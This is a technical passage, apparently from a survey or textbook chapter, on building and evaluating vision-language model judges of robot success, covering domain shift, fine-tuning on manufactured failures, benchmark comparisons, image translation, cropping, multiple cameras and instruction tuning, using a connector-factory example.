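Adding these together gives the bound, because e_sim(h*) + e_real(h*) is λ.

Domain randomisation affects d. Even a thousand random simulations will not look like the factory, but a judge that relies on texture or lighting cannot do well in all of them. Training therefore tends to favour judges that rely on more stable features, such as the latch's position, and these judges are less likely to disagree when the images change.

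It can't help when the two domains define success differently. Suppose the simulated and real videos look exactly alike, so that d = 0, but the simulator counts an attempt as successful once the plug reaches 80% of full depth, while the factory requires a closed latch. If 20% of attempts end between those two points, any judge that sees only the video will get each of them wrong in one domain or the other, so λ = 0.20. A judge that is perfect in simulation will be wrong about 20% of attempts in the factory. In general, a judge's error rates in the two domains add up to at least λ, so reducing its error in simulation raises its minimum possible factory error toward λ.

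Writing the rule into the instruction can bring λ down to zero, because one judge can then give different verdicts on the same video under different rules. But d rises, because the judge may never have trained on the factory's instruction. The training set therefore has to include varied rules as well as varied pictures.

Some methods go further and train a network until its internal description of an image no longer reveals which domain the image came from. This lowers d but can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that the best joint error was much higher using descriptions from one such network than using those from an ordinary pretrained network. A difference in success rates between the domains is enough to cause this. For example, half of the simulated attempts might succeed but only 10% of the factory attempts. If the descriptions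 have identical distributions in both places, any judge that sees only the descriptions must accept the same share of attempts in each, so its error rates in simulation and in the factory add up to at least 40%.

The factory can't calculate λ from unlabelled footage. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually takes some labelled data from the new domain.

### Judges trained on generated failures

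AHA used FailGen to make 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks in a simulator called RLBench, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter VLM on them. To preserve the model's general knowledge, it also included 765,000 ordinary examples of questions about images and object locations in the training data. Robot failures made up about 6% of the mixture. On five general benchmarks, the resulting model scored about 1.5 points lower on average than a comparable model trained without the robot data.

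AHA's yes-or-no answers were right 70% of the time on new tasks in the same simulator, 100% in a second simulator and 64% on RoboFail, a set of real recordings. GPT-4o, given five worked examples, scored 61%, 97% and 57%. LLaVA-v1.5, the model from which AHA was derived, scored 8%, 2% and 0%, far below what guessing would score on a balanced test. Either many of LLaVA's answers were unusable or the tests consist mostly of failures that it accepted. This makes all these scores hard to interpret, because they are plain accuracies, and if the tests are mostly failures, a judge that rejected everything would score close to 100%.

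Guardian's training set combines simulated and real failures. Pacaud and colleagues disturbed attempts in RLBench much as Duan and colleagues had done. For real robots, they turned recordings of successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the footage, or by replacing the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They did not edit the images themselves because image-editing models still produce physically implausible results. They also added examples of faulty written plans.

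They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on different parts of this set and tested it on three collections of real recordings not used in training. Each score below is the average accuracy across judging plans and judging actions, except for RoboVQA, which covers only actions.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
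| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures alone lowered mean accuracy from 71% to 69%. Training on real failures alone raised it to 72%, and training on both raised it to 82%. But the combined set was also larger, with about 31,000 examples, compared with 18,000 simulated and 13,000 real ones. Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from variety.

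Guardian also judged attempts by a real robot arm, which retried or replanned after a rejection. In 60 ordinary trials, the robot succeeded 34 times without a judge, 28 times with the original InternVL3-8B as judge, and 44 times with Guardian. The original model apparently lowered the success rate because it could not tell successes from failures well enough. In another 60 trials, in which a person moved or swapped objects, the robot succeeded 9 times without a judge, 25 times with InternVL3-8B, and 38 times with Guardian. Fine-tuning clearly helped here, even though the training data had not included this model of arm.

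### Judges trained on altered and varied real recordings

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) altered real recordings on a larger scale instead of simulating failures. Their judge scores an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They started with successful recordings from many robots and made failures in two ways. First, they had language models write new instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf. Second, they cut successful videos short. Another model checked each new example. They also added real attempts with human scores from RoboArena, a robot-testing project.

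The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples. On their own human-checked test, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter version's average error from 0.89 to 0.67 points on the five-point scale. The best general-purpose model they tested, GPT-5 mini, had an average error of 0.69.

A comparison using the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version shows how much the manufactured failures contributed.

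| Training data | Error, whole test | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Without manufactured failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Without the manufactured failures, fine-tuning made the judge worse than the original model on the test as a whole, probably because most of the remaining recordings were successes with the top score. But outside RoboArena, the researchers had made the test's failures in the same two ways as the training failures. On RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, adding manufactured ones to the training data made almost no difference. The experiment shows that training on manufactured failures helps a judge recognise other manufactured failures, but not whether it helps with natural ones.

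Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also used the judge to train a robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Robots learned much better from RoboReward's rewards than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robot work. With 20 trials, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the gap between RoboReward and human rewards is uncertain. The trials did not include the original Qwen3-VL, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning.

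ROBOMETER is trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. It learns to estimate progress during successful attempts and to pick the better of two videos. Scoring a failed attempt moment by moment takes a lot of work, but ranking it below a successful attempt at the same task takes no extra labelling. Other pairs contrast a video of the right task with a video of a different one, or a video with a partly rewound copy of itself, which resembles a robot undoing its work.

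Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested ROBOMETER on 976 new recordings from three institutions, using six types of robot or human hand, three of which were absent from its training set. They used Kendall's tau, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. ROBOMETER scored 0.64, and the two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. A version of ROBOMETER trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to its training raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

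In the robot trials where RoboReward rewarded the wrong object, training with ROBOMETER raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with ROBOMETER and did not improve with RoboReward.

Another experiment shows the risk of narrow fine-tuning. After fine-tuning directly on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL raised its score as a successful video went on, but its tau for ordering attempts was only about 0.1. ROBOMETER's tau was 0.44 before any training on RoboFAC and 0.80 afterwards. Its earlier broad training on comparisons seems to have helped it learn from the smaller set.

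Newer general-purpose models have outperformed ROBOMETER on part of its own test. Chen ran several judges on 459 of the recordings that had clear outcomes. ROBOMETER scored a random success above a random failure 82% of the time, compared with 86% to 87% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were given only four frames. At the standard threshold of 0.5, ROBOMETER's balanced accuracy was only 60%, so that threshold suited it badly.

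### Keeping the judge close to the original model

Chen's own judge, RoboJev, comes from JEV-27B-VL, a VLM built for yes-or-no decisions. To limit what the model lost during fine-tuning, Chen added a penalty for moving away from its original answers. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

w × (error on the label) + β × a × [p₀ log(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))].

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of success, p is the new one, w is the example's weight and β sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p = p₀ and grows quickly as p becomes more extreme. If p₀ is 0.70, the divergence is 0.15 at p = 0.90 and 0.78 at p = 0.99. Chen set a to 1 for research recordings from many kinds of robot. Chen set it to 0 for recordings of the main target, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, and for hobbyists' videos,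 so the model could change freely on those examples.

| Test | Original model | RoboJev |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all 268 attempts | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| SO-101, 80 attempts at two new tasks | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| 459 attempts in unfamiliar settings | 79.4% | 78.2% |

These are balanced accuracies on identical inputs. The gain on the SO-101 came almost entirely from tasks that were in the training data. On the two new tasks, RoboJev judged only one more attempt correctly than the original model, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol beat both with 96.3%. The small loss in unfamiliar settings is within the margin of error.

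The penalty probably prevented a larger drop in performance. In unfamiliar settings, the original model ranked a random success above a random failure 90.0% of the time, RoboJev 89.0%, and a version without the penalty 84.7%. Chen trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The trade-off is clearer in an earlier 4-billion-parameter RoboJev, which Chen tested with the adapter's changes at different fractions of full strength. Going from a quarter to full strength raised balanced accuracy on the SO-101 from 84.0% to 89.1% but lowered it in unfamiliar settings from 72.6% to 61.4%. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in unfamiliar settings, where the judge often underestimated success. Their average gap from the actual success rate was about 15 points there, compared with about 3 points on the SO-101.

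### Why fine-tuned judges can lose to their base models

These mostly encouraging results conflict with *FailBench*, where none of the five fine-tuned judges beat the model it started from. Navasardyan and colleagues gave each judge and its base model the same prompts and inputs. The table shows each model's mean balanced accuracy across sources.

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Fine-tuned score | Base score |
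|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense scored about the same as their base models, though FailSense's base model was already close to chance. The other three scored 4 to 9 points lower than their base models. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made these models worse outside their own training data, but several things could have caused the lower scores.

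Two of the three clear losers, RoboFAC and ViFailback, tend to answer "failure" whatever the video shows. RoboFAC did so even on its developers' own recordings, where its base model scored 0.15 higher, so unfamiliar robots can't be the whole explanation. Both judges' developers tested them mostly on failures, which make up 89% of ViFailback's test recordings. If the training sets were similarly lopsided, the judges could have learned that "failure" is usually the right answer. Balancing the training sets might fix this without new recordings.

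*Traces of how people made the failures* could also mislead a judge. When a language model writes the instruction for every manufactured failure, a judge may learn to recognise the language model's phrasing and pay less attention to the video. Guardian's scores partly fit this explanation. On altered recordings like those in its training set, it scored 0.85 and its base model 0.56. But Guardian also beat its base model by 0.74 to 0.58 on UR5-Fail, where a policy's own mistakes caused the failures and people labelled them, so it must have learned something about real failures too.

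Narrow training conditions are a likely cause of some losses. RoboJev improved on familiar tasks but not elsewhere, which fits this explanation well. RoboReward trained on many types of robot and still lost 6 points, so variety among robots is not enough to prevent the problem. Differences in format may matter as well. Guardian was trained on images taken before and after an action. Only two of the sources behind these averages supply such images, and both are among the three where Guardian gained most over its base model. On the other eleven, which supply videos, it averaged 0.60 and its base model 0.64. RoboReward was trained to give scores from 1 to 5, while FailBench tests whether a judge can tell if the attempt succeeded.

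*Forgetting* means that new training overwrites abilities the model already had. The results with weaker adapters and with Chen's penalty suggest that this happens, as does the inspection model described earlier that fell to near chance after training on bare answers. AHA's small losses on general benchmarks suggest that mixing in ordinary data helps, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can still judge an unfamiliar robot.

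No experiment so far has separated these causes. A good one would fine-tune the same model several times, each time changing only the balance of outcomes, the source of the failures or the input format, and score every version on FailBench.

The developers' results and FailBench's can both be right because they measure different things. FailBench measures how a judge does across many laboratories. The factory has one bench, one camera and a few kinds of plug, so RoboJev's rise from 88% to 95% on its home robot is more relevant there. But the factory's attempts will soon change. A new connector is a new task, and RoboJev gained almost nothing on new tasks. A better policy will also fail in new ways.

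### Deciding whether to fine-tune

The factory's engineers could work through these steps in order and stop as soon as the judge is accurate enough.

1. Ask people to label attempts using only the judge's recording, as described earlier. If they can't find the unlatched plugs, add a sensor or move the camera instead of fine-tuning.
2. Write the factory's full success rule into the instruction and test the judge again.
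3. Try the newest general-purpose models. On Chen's two new tasks, two of them beat the fine-tuned judge with fewer images.
4. Set aside labelled real attempts for the final test, in the numbers worked out earlier, before making any training data.
5. Check that the simulator reproduces the event that decides success. If its latch doesn't bend and catch as the real one does, collect real failures instead.
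6. Combine simulated failures with real ones, and use equal numbers of successes and failures. Keep the input format, instructions and success rule the same as they will be in use.
7. Look for traces by giving the fine-tuned judge the instructions with blank images. If it still separates successes from manufactured failures better than chance, rewrite the instructions.
8. Compare the success recall and fail recall of the fine-tuned judge with those of the original on the same real attempts. If they disagree about 30 of the failures, the fine-tuned judge should be right about at least 21 of those before the engineers treat the gain as more than luck.
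9. Repeat the comparison on a type of plug that the training data left out. If the fine-tuned judge does worse there, try a weaker adapter or a penalty like Chen's, or use the judge only for the plugs it trained on.
10. Choose the acceptance threshold using real attempts that are in neither the training set nor the final test, and keep the original model available for comparison when the policy changes.

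## Changing what the judge sees without retraining it

Engineers can sometimes improve a judge's verdicts without changing its weights or the physical task, by redrawing or cropping its images, adding a camera, or rewriting its instruction. A 2023 experiment is an early example of how much the style of a drawing can affect those verdicts.

### Realistic textures for a CLIP judge

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to supply the reward in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. Let s be CLIP's vector for the current image and g its vector for the sentence "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", both scaled to length 1. The cosine reward described earlier is then their dot product:

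R = s · g.

This score also responds to things unrelated to the task, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the researchers wrote a second sentence describing the scene without the goal, "a car in the mountain", whose vector is b. Their method, *goal-baseline regularisation*, moves s towards the line L through b and g before comparing it with g:

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖².

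The point proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the formula gives the original reward, because 1 − ½‖s − g‖² equals s · g for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, only the position along the line matters, so anything in the image that moves s at right angles to the line has no effect. If t is that position, with t = 0 at b and t = 1 at g, the reward becomes 1 − ½(1 − t)²‖g − b‖². Setting α to 1 may discard relevant information, so the researchers tuned α. Most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1.

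With the standard, very plain MountainCar images, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but gave poor guidance on the way there, and the researchers could not train a successful policy with it. They then drew the same hill and car with realistic textures. With regularisation, the reward rose smoothly towards the top of the hill, and policies reached a 100% success rate for most values of the regularisation strength α.

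Only the judge seems to have seen the textures. In the published pseudocode, CLIP receives the image and the learning algorithm receives the environment's state. The policy was also a small network with two layers of 64 units, which suits a few numbers, such as the car's position and speed, much better than images. If the policy never saw the textures, they helped by improving the reward, not by making the car easier to drive. The researchers also stopped episodes from ending early, because an early ending would itself have given the policy information about success.

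The researchers ran a similar comparison on a simulated humanoid robot that had to kneel. It succeeded 36% of the time with the original graphics and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when they also added a fixed camera angled slightly down at the robot. The original camera moved with the robot and could make some tasks impossible to assess, so the new camera may have given the AI judge missing information as well as a more ordinary view. The researchers did not test the new camera with the old textures, and only one of them judged whether the robot succeeded in the videos.

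Realistic images were not enough for weaker judges. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models as its judge, and the other three scored 0%. Even with the largest, it did not learn to cross its arms, a pose that looks much like standing. Today's judges are far more capable than CLIP, and in FailBench they scored about as well on simulated recordings as on real ones. Plain graphics may therefore be a smaller obstacle now than in 2023, at least in simulators that look more realistic than MountainCar.

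### Added familiarity and added evidence

The textures made the picture more familiar to CLIP but added no information about the car, whose position was already visible in the plain picture. A second camera, by contrast, can show the judge a part of the scene that the first camera missed.

Let e*(O) be the lowest error rate that any judge could reach with the record O. An actual judge's error rate is then

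error = e*(O) + avoidable error.

Suppose engineers compute a new record f(O) from the original record O, for example by restyling or cropping it. Then e*(f(O)) ≥ e*(O), because a judge that has O could apply f itself. Such a change can reduce only the avoidable error. If they add a measurement M instead, e*(O, M) ≤ e*(O), because a judge could ignore M. A real judge may fail to ignore M when it should, so adding M can still make its verdicts worse.

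For the connector factory's overhead video, that minimum was 4 errors per 100 attempts. If the factory's judge makes 15, restyling the video can remove at most 11. A side camera that shows the latch could bring the minimum close to zero, but the judge would still have to interpret the new view correctly.

### Translating simulated images into realistic ones

Somebody had to make the MountainCar textures by hand, whereas *image translation* trains a network to convert the images. Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) used it in *RL-CycleGAN* to train robot arms in simulation to pick up real objects.

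Their starting point was an existing method called CycleGAN. One network, G, turns a simulated image x into a realistic one, and another, F, turns a real image y into a simulated-looking one. For each direction, a further network learns to tell translated images from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it. The training needs no matching pairs of simulated and real images. A further penalty compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

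L_cycle = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖².

The penalty can be low even when the translation changes the scene. As Rao and colleagues explain, G can hide information about the original in the translated image, or it can alter the scene in a way that F always reverses. In the factory, G could draw an open latch as closed and leave a faint trace in the pixels that lets F restore the open latch perfectly. The penalty would be zero, but a judge looking at the translated image would see a closed latch.

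The researchers observed larger versions of this problem. Without the there-and-back penalty, the translator deleted objects, added others and blurred the position of the gripper. With the penalty, objects still appeared or vanished occasionally. Their remedy uses the value function that the robot is learning, Q, which estimates the future reward of an action a in a given scene. Since translation should not change which grasps will work, they penalised differences between three estimates:

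q₁ = Q_sim(x, a), q₂ = Q_real(G(x), a), q₃ = Q_sim(F(G(x)), a)

L_scene = (q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)².

The same penalty applied to real images translated in the other direction. The table shows how often a real robot grasped unfamiliar objects after training only on simulated attempts.

| Images used to train the policy | Successful real grasps |
|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 21% |
| Simulator with random variations | 37% |
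| Translated, without the there-and-back penalty | 29% |
| Translated with CycleGAN | 61% |
| Translated with GraspGAN, which also preserves object outlines | 63% |
| Translated with RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

The translators learned from 580,000 real grasping attempts. In a separate test with only 5,000 real attempts, the robot still reached a 75% success rate, but its policy also trained directly on those attempts.

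These results are for policies, and a translator's mistakes matter more for a judge. A policy that trains on a very large number of images can tolerate a few with a missing object, but a single wrong detail in a translated image can reverse a judge's verdict. In the factory, that detail is a latch a few pixels wide. The scene penalty could in principle carry over to judges. Engineers could train a small network on the simulator's labels to read the latch's state, then penalise the translator whenever translation changes that reading.

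The danger is greater when the two collections have different success rates, as it is for networks trained to hide which domain an image came from. If open latches are more common in the simulated images than in the photographs, the translator can match the photographs' overall statistics only by making some open latches look closed. Balancing the success rates before training removes that pressure, but it requires labels for the photographs.

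Newer image and video generators can restyle a frame from a written description, without training on factory photographs. But they can also invent details, and Pacaud and colleagues avoided image editing for a similar reason. Some generators accept an outline or depth map of the scene as a constraint, but a half-millimetre gap at a latch may be too small to appear in either.

### Checking a translator with paired frames

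A simulator can draw the same plug twice and change only the latch. To test a translator, the engineers could make 200 such pairs, with varied plugs, positions and lighting, and translate all 400 images. People who don't know the simulator's labels would then mark each latch as open or closed in both the originals and the translations.

Suppose people read every original correctly but mark 30 of the 200 open latches as closed after translation. The translator has then hidden 15% of the failures, and a judge that reads the pictures as people do will accept those plugs, however good it is. The engineers should separately count closed latches drawn as open, because those errors lower success recall rather than fail recall. Even if people find no errors in 200 translated open latches, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

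Next, the judge reads both versions. If its accuracy rises on the translated images and people still read them correctly, the original style was part of the problem. If it becomes more confident on images that people now misread, the translator is adding evidence that wasn't in the originals.

Photographs of a real plug in the same positions would be a useful third version. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the photographs with its accuracy on the untranslated simulator images would show how much the simulated look lowers accuracy, which FailBench could not measure.

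### Cropping to the decisive region

A judge watching footage of a whole workspace may overlook the small area that shows whether the attempt worked. Navasardyan and colleagues tested having the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, choose where to crop the video. It saw four frames and the task description, drew a rectangle around the relevant area, and then judged the attempt from the cropped video. They left video from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist, uncropped.

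Cropping raised Gemini's mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors, so the change in the average understates how many verdicts changed. Much of the gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where accuracy rose from 0.693 to 0.800. On the other sources combined, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and introduced 134 errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

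The effect depended on the judge as well as the crop. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on SimplerEnv stayed at 0.727 when it was given the rectangles Gemini had drawn. Poor rectangles can also lower a judge's score. On UR5-Fail, Gemma scored 0.842 with full frames, 0.849 with Gemini's rectangles and 0.727 with its own.

A further experiment helps explain why cropping worked. Gemini drew the rectangles, and Gemma judged the same attempts in four ways.

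| What Gemma received | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 |
| Full frame, black outside the rectangle | 0.784 |
| Crop at its original size | 0.787 |
| Crop enlarged to the size of the full frame | 0.774 |

Blacking out the surroundings did almost as well as cropping, even though it added no detail. The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from removing distractions. Cropping could help more with a judge that shrinks large images before reading them, as the inspection model InspectVLM does, because cropping the original footage first preserves more detail in the decisive region.

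Cropping can also remove evidence. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL, where most failures are time-outs, and by 4 points on a source whose failures often involve the wrong object. In both cases the crop may have cut out objects that the robot should have moved. On REASSEMBLE, whose assembly tasks are most like the factory's, cropping corrected 12 verdicts but made 9 others wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that cropping does not teach a model to recognise contact. The connector factory could still try it with almost no effort, because its camera is fixed and an engineer could draw one rectangle by hand.

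### Adding synchronised cameras

Extra cameras can capture details that cropping a single camera's image can't recover. Liang and colleagues repeated the RRM-Bench-1K test of progress and setbacks with several synchronised views instead of one. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for progress and setbacks. They don't measure whether a judge's final verdict is correct.

GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments in 205 clips filmed with three cameras. Its score rose from 0.635 with the main camera to 0.727 with all three, a gain of 0.092, and its score on setbacks alone rose from 0.348 to 0.514. A majority vote over three separate single-camera answers scored 0.048 lower than a single answer based on all three views, so the model was combining the views. The gain was nearly as large, 0.086, on clips where each view was sufficient by itself, so extra views can apparently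 make evidence easier to read even when one view already contains it.

Other models gained less under the same conditions, with GPT-5.6 Terra improving by 0.042 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.022. When general-purpose models received the whole sequence instead of pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.045, but voting over separate views beat the combined input for all four models compared. An engineer with three cameras should therefore test both methods, which use the same images.

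Among the specialised judges, four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained between 0.072 and 0.101 on attempts recorded by three cameras, and SOLE-R1, a judge that explains its progress scores, gained 0.048. Both have separate inputs for different cameras. They did better with a poor main view and two others than with a good view alone, so the additional cameras were supplying what the main one missed. However, Robo-Dopamine expects three images and received the same image three times in the single-camera test, which may explain some of its gain. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one picture, did not gain.

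The order of the cameras also affected the answers. In a test on 18 clips, all seven specialised judges changed more answers when a different camera counted as the main one than when the same input was rerun. The factory should settle on one order before it measures the judge's recalls.

A side camera helps the factory only if the latch is visible from the side. If the housing hides the latch from every direction, adding cameras won't help, and the factory needs force or sound recordings. Four of FailBench's sources include such recordings, but the benchmark gave its judges only images, so it doesn't show how much the recordings would have helped.

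### Infrared images for a model trained on photographs

A new sensor may produce data unlike anything the judge was trained on. *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description* (Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) addresses this problem on a 3D printer. Its system, VLM-IRIS, uses an infrared camera to check whether a printed part is on the printer's bed. An ordinary camera barely shows the part in the dark, but an infrared camera can distinguish it by its temperature.

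CLIP is built for colour photographs, but an infrared image has only one number per pixel. The researchers turned these numbers into pictures using greyscale and two standard colour scales, magma and viridis. For each answer, "present" and "absent", they wrote several sentences and averaged the sentences' vectors. CLIP's answer was the one whose average vector was closest to the image's vector. They tested CLIP on 100 images of a bed at about 34°C and 100 of a bed at about 85°C. Half of the images showed a part.

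| Colouring | Accuracy, cool bed | Accuracy, hot bed |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 99% | 83% |
| Magma | 100% | 92% |
| Viridis | 95% | 88% |

The infrared camera gave CLIP new evidence. Colouring the images added none, because the colours were computed from the same temperatures, but it changed which mistakes CLIP made. On the hot bed, CLIP missed 17 of the 50 parts in greyscale and 8 in magma, and it never reported a part on an empty bed with either. In viridis it missed only one part but reported a part on 11 of the 50 empty beds. Mahjourian and Nguyen suggest that viridis made uneven heat look like the edge of an object. If a factory counted "present" as success, those 11 would be false accepts.

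The researchers changed the wording to suit each colour scale, so the colours may not explain the whole difference. Wording alone clearly affected accuracy. On the hot bed, using a single sentence for each answer instead of an average of several lowered accuracy from 83% to 70% for greyscale and from 92% to 83% for magma.

Detecting a part is much easier than judging whether a robot has seated a connector, and a plastic latch at room temperature would probably show little contrast in infrared. A closer equivalent for the factory might be a graph of the insertion force, which may drop suddenly when the latch snaps shut. The graph would give the judge new evidence, but the engineers would have to test whether the judge reads such graphs correctly. A simple rule applied directly to the force readings might be more reliable.

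### Tuning the instruction on a few demonstrations

Sometimes the pictures are adequate but the instruction is too vague. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a method called Demo2Reward to rewrite instructions automatically from successful demonstrations. They used three demonstrations for each simulated task and ten for a task on a real robot.

The method first cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning but end at successively later moments. A person or simulator labels each clip according to whether the task is complete at its end. A second VLM reads the current instruction, the judge's error rates with it, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and writes a new instruction for the judge, whose weights don't change. If the judge does better on the clips with the new instruction, the method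 keeps it. It repeats this rewriting and testing 100 times in each of ten separate runs, then selects the best instruction.

"Better" has a particular meaning here. The score is

fail recall + 0.01 × success recall,

because the researchers were mainly worried about false accepts. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 and a perfect judge 1.01, so there is little incentive to recognise successes. Separate runs are partly a precaution against getting stuck on an instruction that rejects everything.

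The table gives results for four simulated tasks. Each cell shows the share of clips that the judge accepted before and after tuning.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

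For the can, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84, but the judge may have become more useful as a source of rewards. If 10% of attempts succeed, then at these rates the original judge accepts more than two failures for every success, while the tuned one accepts about 69% of the successes and no failures. For the square nut, tuning removed a few false accepts, but the judge still rejected 93% of the finished clips. A factory that must avoid discarding good work would need to give success recall more weight.

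All these figures come from the demonstrations used to tune the method, so they probably overstate its accuracy. The unfinished clips also come from successful attempts and include no dropped cans or jammed nuts. The 100% fail recall on these clips is therefore little evidence that the method would catch such failures.

Training robots with the tuned judge is a better test, because the judge has to assess new attempts. A real arm learning to put a lid on a pot had a success rate 20 points higher after about 100 attempts with the tuned instruction than with the original. The tuned instruction did about as well as a reward based on the gripper's measured position. Success rates also improved in simulation, by up to 40 points on some tasks.

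Many of the rewritten instructions describe the objects and the required final position more precisely, which addresses criterion shift. Others rely on incidental details of the images. One requires a small green dot near the spout of a coffee machine, although the task is to push a mug under it. Another calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model misidentifies its color when it is beside the gripper. A third requires a box to be closed and lifted off the table, when the task was only to close it. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations. But an engineer can find and delete such details by reading the instructions, which is impossible with the weights of a fine-tuned judge.

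### Costs and warning signs

The changes differ in what they cost and in how an engineer would notice that they had gone wrong.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic textures | Appearance shift | Artwork for each simulated scene | Verdicts change with the texture while the scene stays the same |
| Image translation | Appearance shift | Many real images, or a generator call for each frame | People misread the outcome in translated images |
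| Cropping | Evidence too small to notice | An extra model call, or one rectangle drawn by hand | The decisive part lies outside the rectangle |
| More cameras | Missing evidence | Hardware, synchronisation and more images per verdict | Verdicts depend on the order of the cameras |
| Infrared with colouring | Missing evidence, then appearance shift | A sensor, and labelled images for choosing the colours | Errors appear with one colour scale but not another |
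| Tuned instruction | Criterion shift and some appearance shift | Labelled demonstrations and many judge calls before use | The judge rejects real successes, or the text mentions irrelevant details |

The connector factory should first make the hidden latch visible to the judge. A side camera, one hand-drawn rectangle and a full written rule would cost little and be easy to inspect. Image translation makes sense mainly for attempts in the simulator, and only if the paired-frame check confirms that it preserves the latch.

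None of these changes protects the judge from policy-induced shift, because an engineer chooses the crop, camera angle and wording to expose the failures seen so far. A new policy might leave the latch open on the far side, out of the side camera's view.

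## Training a policy against a judge that may be wrong

A judge that sorts finished recordings well can still be a poor source of rewards, because training on its scores moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the judge scores highly by mistake. If the connector factory uses the judge only to filter recordings, the judge's mistakes are limited to attempts the policy has already made.

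Let E_π denote the average over attempts by a policy π. With J for the judge's score and Y for the true outcome, as before,

E_π[J] = E_π[Y] + E_π[J − Y].

Training chooses π to make the left side large, and a rise in the judge's average error increases it as much as an equal rise in real success. A labelled test estimates the last term only for the policy that produced the test recordings, and training then replaces that policy. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a plug lying across the socket, and the current policy leaves one there once in 1,000 attempts. If the judge is used to filter that policy's recordings, it lets through one of these failures per 1,000 recordings. But a policy that left every plug lying across the socket would get a perfect score without connecting anything.

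Liang and colleagues tested robot judges and concluded that a judge needs to be more accurate the more strongly its scores are optimised, and that none of the judges they tested is accurate enough to supply moment-by-moment rewards. They suggest using judges to select attempts and reject known bad behaviour before training a whole policy against the judges' scores.

### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

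Some of a judge's errors do not harm the policy trained against it. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, trained a policy in a simulator together with a network that predicts the reward from the camera image and the action. They then changed how the scene looked, froze the reward network and continued training the policy on its predictions instead of true rewards. They call this Predicted Reward Fine-tuning. The reward network learned its task from the simulator's true rewards, so it is not a pretrained judge, but the argument for using it applies to any judge whose errors have the same form.

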